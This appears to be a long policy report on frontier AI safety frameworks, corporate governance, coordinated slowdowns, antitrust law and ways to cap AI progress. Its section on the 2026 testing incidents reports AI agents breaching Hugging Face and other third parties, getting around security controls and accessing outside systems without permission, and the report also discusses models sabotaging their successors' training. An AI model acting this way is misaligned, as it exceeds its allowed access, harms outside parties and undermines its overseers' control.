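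Anthropic (2026) assessed the results in February, when it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The need to meet ASL-3 had pushed staff to build better filters, and Anthropic activated that level in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. Determining whether a model had crossed a risk threshold was harder than expected. Anthropic's models came to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial left the matter ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

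Anthropic also concluded that it might be impossible for one company alone to provide the safeguards it had sketched for the higher levels. It could have defined those levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) therefore separates the company's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises both lists as they now stand in version 3.4.

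| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
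| Sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors | Describe the model's abilities, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that the model will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, test alignment, run ambitious security projects and get an outside review | Make a strong argument that covers leading states and the developer's own insiders, including its chief executive |

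Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations on basic weapons and sabotage, but does not guarantee that it will. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it calls ambitious but achievable. These goals are not binding, and Anthropic promises only to grade its own progress towards them in public.

The biggest loss was the commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the old commitment was weaker than many people believed. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Every commitment therefore depended on what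 rivals did, but this condition was in a footnote.

### Changes since February

Anthropic has amended version 3 four times. In April it said that it might pause even when the policy did not require it, and it gave the Trust the power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In July it limited access to the complete Risk Report to a group of at least 200 employees; previously, all staff with ordinary clearance could read it. It also agreed to disclose when it removes material from the public version.

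The most important amendments concern the threshold for automated AI research, because crossing it triggers several of the policy's strongest promises. In February the threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. A model now crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also crosses the threshold if the overall pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, compared with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to research.

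Suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one, so it would have to grow 81-fold. Now suppose human-led progress slows to threefold a year, and AI researchers bring it back up to ninefold. AI has doubled the pace of research compared with what it would otherwise have been, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed because the observed rate has not changed. It argues that the trend might just continue then, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration. That is a fair reason, but AI could be doing much of the research before the strongest promises apply.

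### Karnofsky's defence and the critics

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, argues that the old commitments had started to distort Anthropic's judgement. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would force the company to stop work, everyone involved was under pressure to find that it had not. He felt this pressure himself, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. He also thinks people work harder towards a difficult goal when they can reach it. The higher safety levels were so far out of reach that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work or carry on with small improvements.

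Karnofsky's case against a promise to pause depends on the grey area that Anthropic found in its biology tests. A company may spend years unable to show that its models are safe or to convince anyone else that they are dangerous. Karnofsky expects that if it paused during that time, it would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to recruit and raise money. Some developers close to the frontier would treat the pause as an opportunity. In the two-lab example, this is like facing a rival that is certain to be hasty, where a lab does better by being careful only if it puts its own loss from a catastrophe above 5,000.

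Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic probably wouldn't have paused anyway, and that admitting this is better than leaving in place a promise it would break. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover models that the public cannot use. But they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a public sign that something was wrong, while a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead will attract much less attention. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

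They also argue, by Anthropic's own logic, that if the obstacle is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. This objection was stronger in March 2026 than it is now, because Amodei has since proposed binding national tests and further legislation.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is harsher. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Karnofsky would agree with that description but sees flexibility as a strength. They disagree about how far to trust the people who will use that flexibility.

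Anthropic's November delay supports the case for flexibility, because no rule forced the company to slow down. But Karnofsky had doubted that such a policy would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own, and six weeks is significant by Amodei's account. Perhaps the old commitment was more realistic than its replacement implied, at least for short delays, though the higher safety levels might have required a pause of years.

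### What companies promise if rivals are careless

An appendix to Anthropic's policy sets out what it will do in three situations:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
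- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay as needed until it matches their overall level of protection.
- If a competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commits Anthropic to a delay when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. According to the race argument, this is the most dangerous case, and it may well be the one Anthropic faces. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Since April, it has stated in the appendix that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it has not committed to doing so.

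OpenAI's equivalent, the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, starts with stricter requirements but lets the company relax them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its 2025 versions, is looser. It presents its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and says that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

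OpenAI's clause is the easiest for outsiders to check because OpenAI has to announce when it uses the clause. Only Anthropic's also includes a promise to stop and wait if the company is far ahead. All three companies can still do less than they think the industry needs if a rival does less. This is a sensible position in an assurance game, and it could help them all stay careful if they could see each other's precautions. If they can't, each has to guess, and a wrong guess about one rival's carelessness could lower standards at all three.

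### Boards and trusts

In most companies the board can overrule the chief executive by replacing them. OpenAI's board tried this on 17 November 2023, when it removed Sam Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with it. The board's formal position was very strong, because it was the board of a charity that controlled the company, and investors had no vote.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. This showed that directors cannot run an AI company if its staff and main investor are ready to rebuild it elsewhere. It was not a direct test of whether a board can stop an unsafe model, because the directors had not given a specific danger as their reason for removing Altman.

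In October 2025, OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release. Under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, directors must put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' interests on safety and security. These powers are clearer than the charity's were in 2023, and two state governments now have a reason to take an interest. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are largely supervising themselves.

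Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company mainly by choosing board members. As Anthropic described it in 2023, five trustees with no financial stake in the company hold a special class of shares that lets them, over time, elect a majority of the board. A large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trustees cannot veto a change to the safety policy, and they can block a decision to go ahead only when it depends heavily on marginal risk.

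This exception could still become important if rivals keep releasing powerful models. "Others are doing it anyway" will then be the natural argument for going ahead, and the policy requires the Trust to vote on that argument. However, the chief executive and the officer write the justification, and they can avoid the vote by giving a different one. Like OpenAI's board, the Trust would also need employees and investors to accept its decision, and Anthropic's investors now include public shareholders.

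### How well companies keep their promises

The most systematic study of past promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues. Sixteen companies signed up to eight commitments in 2023 and 2024, including testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights and reporting on their models' limits. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

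OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was slightly above half. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company with excellent security scores zero if it says nothing about it, and some secrecy about defences is sensible. The sample also includes firms such as Adobe and IBM, for which stolen frontier weights are a smaller concern. The low scores therefore show that the public could not tell whether companies had kept their commitments, but not that most companies had broken them.

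The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* uses expert judgement instead. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on eight companies for 35 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Outside experts then graded each company in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, got a D or just below. In "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as humans, no company got better than a D.

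The grades depend on how strict the experts are. A company also scores higher if it publishes more and answers the survey. The institute is not neutral either, since it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades, because most of these problems affect all the companies. Like Wang and colleagues' work, it also suggests that companies differ a great deal, which would be strange if competition alone determined how careful each one could be.

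Anthropic's roadmap is a smaller test of the newer, softer kind of promise. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding weaknesses in its filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with bounties run between April and September. This supports Karnofsky's view that people meet achievable goals. However, Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result, and the work did not require it to slow down.

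### The testing incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's cybersecurity test of an AI agent harmed another company. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had breached some of its systems, but did not know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the agent was its own and had been taking the test (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

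OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face incident mainly as a security failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* traces the intrusion chiefly to a research model used only inside the company, and concludes that the company's models had used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. OpenAI then reviewed past activity and found more cases. In some, agents got around security controls, and in others they posted unwanted material on other people's sites, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). OpenAI also announced changes to its security, monitoring and alignment work, and the evaluation group METR published its own investigation.

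Other developers had similar problems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that by the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models accessed outside systems without permission during evaluations, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own. The accord, which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all signed, asks companies to prevent such access.

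These incidents show a gap in most safety frameworks. Filters applied at release don't cover unreleased models, and testers may switch safeguards off on purpose to see what a model can do. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some models in internal use, but these may not include models still under evaluation. A company can largely close this gap itself by isolating and monitoring its own tests, without waiting for rivals or governments. Three leading developers failed to do so, partly because they did not foresee what the models would do, which suggests that competition does not explain every lapse.

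The disclosures also count in the companies' favour. OpenAI looked for further cases and contacted the people affected, and Anthropic and Meta reported incidents of their own. But outsiders learned of most of these cases only because a developer chose to disclose them, so there may be others.

### The race to the top

Anthropic justifies its place at the frontier with what it calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can improve the whole industry. Rivals can copy its published safety methods, and its risk analyses help the public to oversee AI. It also competes with them for staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He finds that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

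There is evidence that practices spread between companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that have followed it. Some have also introduced similar filters against biological weapons. Anthropic was not the only cause, since METR had promoted the idea to developers and governments asked for such frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Practices that take little time or effort also spread more easily, and a rival can publish a framework in a few weeks without slowing down.

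A company's example can also lead others to lower their standards. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will cite version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without copying its Risk Reports. Anthropic's example could presumably have that effect in 2026 if it was strong enough to raise standards in 2023.

The main difficulty, which Amodei concedes, is that the strategy works best for the leading company, and being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate. Some former insiders seem to agree. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent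 months, and that some accuse it of pushing the industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

Nobody can observe a world in which Anthropic was never founded, so neither side can prove its case. The answer depends on whether other developers would have moved almost as fast without it. If so, Anthropic's example brought some real improvements and little time was lost. If Anthropic's models pushed OpenAI and Google to release theirs months earlier, the improvements have to make up for the lost time. Mowshowitz also points to a concession in Amodei's essay that a company can still raise standards from second place, though less powerfully. A developer that believed this could keep its hiring methods and its published research while staying slightly behind the frontier.

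Anthropic's six-week delay may provide some evidence of whether one company's restraint spreads to its rivals. If OpenAI or Google also postpones a training run, that restraint will have spread in a form that requires a sacrifice from rivals, which publishing a framework never did. If they use the time to pull ahead, Karnofsky's doubts about acting alone will look justified.

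## How rival companies could slow down together

When Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks, OpenAI and Google had no obligation to do the same. Under a pact, each company would slow down only if the others did too.

In the two-lab example, suppose both labs are hasty and each would lose L = 2,000 in a catastrophe. A lab that turns careful alone ends up 24 worse off, but if both turn careful together, each gains 160. At L = 200, both labs would still gain by signing a pact to be careful, but each would be tempted to cheat, so the pact would also need a penalty.

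### What a pact needs

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes one way for AI developers to slow down together. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and tells the others, who pause related work. They all study the problem and resume once they have adequate safeguards. The paper describes four versions: developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, they sign an agreement, they share a single auditor whose tests bind them all, or the law requires them to pause.

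Companies have to agree on which failed test would trigger a slowdown before they know whose model will fail it. Anthropic's ambiguous biology tests suggest that this is difficult. The companies also need a way to check on each other and legal permission to coordinate, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

Companies that stay out of a pact could also catch up with those that join. Moonshot is about three months behind the leading American developers, so it might catch up in three months if they stopped improving their models, or in six if they continued at half speed. It could take longer, because followers learn from the leaders' models and would have less to learn from. A pact could lift its limits when an outsider gets close, much as OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards, but the slowdown would then last only as long as the lead.

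### The calls for a slowdown

*Pacing the Frontier*, which the employees signed in July 2026, asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, so that slowing down would be an option. It did not ask for a slowdown. The list of signatories has since grown to 1,386, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Schulman added that he would like the labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, thinks pacing works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

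Also in July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for the industry.

The requests became more direct in September. On the 6th, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind" that called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. Pachocki believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. On the same day, OpenAI reported strong progress towards an automated AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028.

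Two days later, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The government's response that day was discouraging. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

On 12 September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). By 16 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had also said that AI development needed to slow down (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

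### Amodei's first two steps

The first step needs no agreement between companies. Each frontier developer would host a team of embedded evaluators from an organisation such as METR and give them an office, badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its safety practices and keeping its commitments, and report incidents. They would also help assess alignment in finished models and in the training that produces them. Amodei takes the idea partly from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

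Amodei calls the second step "democratic coordination". Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". They would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He concedes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A third step would be to seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

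In an earlier essay, Amodei had called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would continue even if every company in the democracies slowed down. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both developments make a slowdown more desirable, but they don't make China more likely to join one.

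Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to work on alignment. He thinks the time would be more useful now than in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers now worry about. But the American lead over China is probably three to nine months, so a pact between American companies could use up that lead before gaining even one year, unless China also slowed down or export controls lengthened the lead.

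### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. The text itself has the plainer title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). It commits each company that trains and deploys frontier models to four layers of control:

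1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They must also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended.
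4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

These commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and best practices as models improve. The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later, but that the companies are committed to them either way.

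None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord is closer to Amodei's first step than to his second, but it is weaker than that first step because a company could satisfy the third layer with an auditor who visits once a year. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the text doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what makes them independent. A firm could help to design a company's controls, agree to examine only some of them, and then write a favourable report, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different degrees of rigour. Desai's objection is sound, although her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who can do them.

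The accord probably means more change for some signatories than for others. Anthropic already had internal risk assessments, a procedure for outside review and a trust that oversees them. For a company with a poor record on safety governance, an independent board committee could be a real change if it had the power to act.

Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The regular meetings are the most likely route from the accord to a joint slowdown. Companies that meet to update their standards could eventually agree on a test that every model must pass before its developer trains the next one, though such an agreement might breach competition law.

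### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn the most blatant kinds, such as price-fixing and simple agreements to limit output, without considering whether they had any benefits. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

An agreement to hold back better models looks a lot like a limit on output, and American courts may not accept the companies' best argument for it, which is that racing makes AI unsafe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society made a similar argument, defending its ban on competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition,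 and a court could not reopen the question. AI companies would do better to argue that a shared safety test improves the product and makes customers more willing to use it, since courts can weigh that kind of benefit.

European law is more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit or control "technical development", and it applies to American companies if their agreement affects the European market. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though the carmakers had not fixed prices. An agreement is exempt if it brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. AI companies that agreed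 to slow down would have to prove all this, and the consumer benefit could be hard to show because most of the people whom a slowdown protects are not their customers.

Neither American nor European courts have ruled on a pact to slow AI, so the table gives likely treatment only.

| What the companies do together | Likely treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Ask governments for a law that slows everyone | Lawful; American courts protect joint lobbying |
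| Share attack reports and methods of testing | Usually lawful, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Write a safety standard with objective criteria that any developer can meet | Usually lawful; courts look at its effects and at who controlled the process |
| Agree not to release a model until it passes a common test | Uncertain; depends on how narrow the test is and who applies it |
| Agree on release dates, a cap on training compute or a maximum rate of progress | Probably unlawful without a statute or other government authority |

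The last row includes the limits on speed in Amodei's second step, which explains why he thinks government support is necessary. Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, because Section 1 applies only to agreements, and a company that admits evaluators, isolates its tests or withholds a model is making its own decision. It may even copy a careful rival, provided it decides independently.

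That condition is harder to demonstrate when chief executives publicly endorse each other's plans. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that by 21 September a lawsuit had accused the four companies of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. Similar behaviour is not enough to prove an agreement, and the plaintiffs will also have to explain why the defendants kept releasing models so quickly. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep safety talks vague. Those lawyers would also want to avoid remarks like the one Huang made to reporters after the White House meeting, that developers were "moving together as one".

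Trump's signature does not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the approval of government officials did not excuse oil companies that had conspired to fix prices, because Congress had not authorised it. The Justice Department can say that it does not intend to sue over a particular agreement, but customers can still sue for triple damages, so only Congress can offer complete protection.

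AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", or building a barrier against new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), who come from a different political direction, call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose a structure for safety talks to use until Washington shows real leadership. One view in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a debate published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, is that no exemption is needed because existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation on safety. The debate also considers clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies as an alternative to an exemption.

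Guidance would probably be enough for shared tests and incident reports, but a speed limit would need more, because private parties could still sue. A narrow exemption could cover only agreements that a public body had approved and could cancel. The Defense Production Act is a partial precedent. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. However, Congress wrote the act mainly to expand supply, so it would be an odd basis for slowing an industry down.

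### What companies did from October to December

There is little public sign of a joint slowdown. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Gemini 4 Carbon, available only to selected users, had taken first place on Artificial Analysis's index, nine points above Gemini 4 Argon.

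Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's November newsletter reported that this was above the earlier trend. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. The record rose by five points in the 67 days between the two releases, while the earlier rate of about 14 points a year would have added about 2.6. One jump of this size could be partly noise, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched the new score by 17 November.

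OpenAI and Anthropic showed some restraint, but they decided on their pauses separately. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

Release dates and scores do not establish whether research slowed. A model released in November may have finished most of its training in the summer, before any agreement. A company can also release several variants of one model in quick succession while its main research programme makes no progress. Scores can rise because a model spends longer on each question. A score above the old trend is also compatible with a slowdown, because AI had started to speed up AI research over the summer and the score might have been even higher without the extra caution.

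If every company stopped releasing models, their internal research could still continue at full speed. On 8 September OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than Astra, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Anthropic has paused general releases, but outsiders can infer little from this about how the company uses its newest models in its own research.

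Companies' internal figures would be better evidence. Kahn reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Its median researcher spent more than $600 a day on computing to run agents, and one at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

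These figures measure effort, and an agent's day of work may produce much less progress than a person's. They also come from one company, which chose what to publish, and they cover the weeks before the September essays. If OpenAI published the same figures for December, outsiders could at least see whether the growth in automated research had slowed. If Google and Anthropic did too, each company would have some evidence about its rivals, which a lab needs in an assurance game.

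### Who should set the pace

Some critics object to the idea of a pact between companies. David Karpf, who studies politics and technology, argues that the industry should not be setting its own pace. The companies would balance their own risks against their own profits, so they might all agree on a pace that is still too fast for everyone else. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race are the only way to reduce the harm to Americans, who bear the consequences of the developers' decisions.

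The advocates of pacing mostly agree that companies should not set the pace alone. Pachocki wants mandatory rules, the July statement is addressed to the government, and Amodei argues that slower progress would give society time for public debate. But the government does not want to set the pace either. Trump said that AI firms should police themselves, and Congress is deadlocked. Until that changes, competition between companies will in practice set the pace unless they agree on one jointly. This is a good argument for a temporary pact, but companies could also use it to justify a permanent one.

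A second objection is that the companies would profit. A joint slowdown could spare them the cost of training new models and give them longer to earn money from the ones they have. It could also preserve their ranking and make it harder for new companies to compete, especially if it required tests that only a large company could afford. Anthropic and OpenAI both have reasons to please investors. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He sees this as a reason companies might agree to it, but an antitrust lawyer would recognise it as a reason companies form cartels.

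The reply is that a limit on frontier AI mainly restrains the leading companies. Smaller developers could keep improving until they reached the limit, so the leaders would lose some of their advantage. This holds only if the rules apply above a high threshold of capability and the leaders do not write them to suit themselves. A profit motive also doesn't make the danger less real. The public can benefit from a rule that companies like, as it does from many safety standards, but the companies' support gives it more reason to insist that outsiders set the limit and check compliance.

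Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, suspects that the companies do not mean what they say. He points to technology companies' long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. This accusation is easier to check than most claims about motives, because American companies have to disclose their federal lobbying, and a company that wants a binding limit on its own speed can support a specific bill.

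## What a slowdown would limit and who would check it

A pact to slow down needs a quantity for its members to cap. The quantity should rise with the danger, be hard to manipulate and be checkable by rivals. Companies and researchers have mostly discussed four candidates: training compute, perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), combined scores on many tests, and the amount of AI research done by AI.

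| What to limit | Does it track danger? | How a company could get round it | Can a rival check it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Less each year, as algorithms improve | Better algorithms; training on a stronger model's outputs | Partly, since large data centres are hard to hide |
| Perplexity | Only for the first stage of training | More effort on later stages; a deliberately spoiled score | Only with inside access and a shared test text |
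| Combined test score | For general ability, less so for specific dangers | Testing a model half-heartedly | Yes for released models, no for internal ones |
| Automated AI research | Closely, if the main fear is runaway progress | Relabelling who did the work | Only from inside the company |

### Training compute

A fixed cap on compute gets weaker every year because developers learn to do more with each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about six each year.

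If training were capped at 10^26 operations, a model trained at the cap a year later would be as capable as one that needed 6 × 10^26 operations at the start. After two years, it would match one that needed 3.6 × 10^27. To hold capability constant, the companies would have to halve the cap every 4.6 months. After about 15 months, a developer with a tenth of the permitted compute could build a model as good as the original cap allowed at the start.

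The cap would still slow progress. Without it, if companies quadrupled their training compute each year, effective compute would grow 24-fold a year instead of sixfold. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, so progress under the cap would be about 56% as fast. The figure could be lower if researchers need ever larger runs to find better algorithms, or higher if AI speeds up the search.

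Frontier models also need less compute than many outsiders had assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, which is the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

The forum user backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training, and calls it bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large data centres. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold. But 10^26 operations is not much for a state. The Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia could do that many in about five weeks if its chips ran at 40% of their rated speed.

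A different kind of cap would cover all the compute a company spends on research, including small experiments. This would slow progress on algorithms too, since compute is, according to Kaplan, "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Compliance would be harder to check, because a data centre full of experiments looks much like one serving customers.

### Perplexity

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. In later stages, mainly reinforcement learning, developers reward it for good results on tasks such as coding. Perplexity measures only the first stage. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Find the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each,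 and average them:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the pretraining loss. A lower loss is better. If a model gave four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4, the negative logarithms would be 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92, and the loss would be their average, 0.80. The perplexity would be about 2.2, meaning the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

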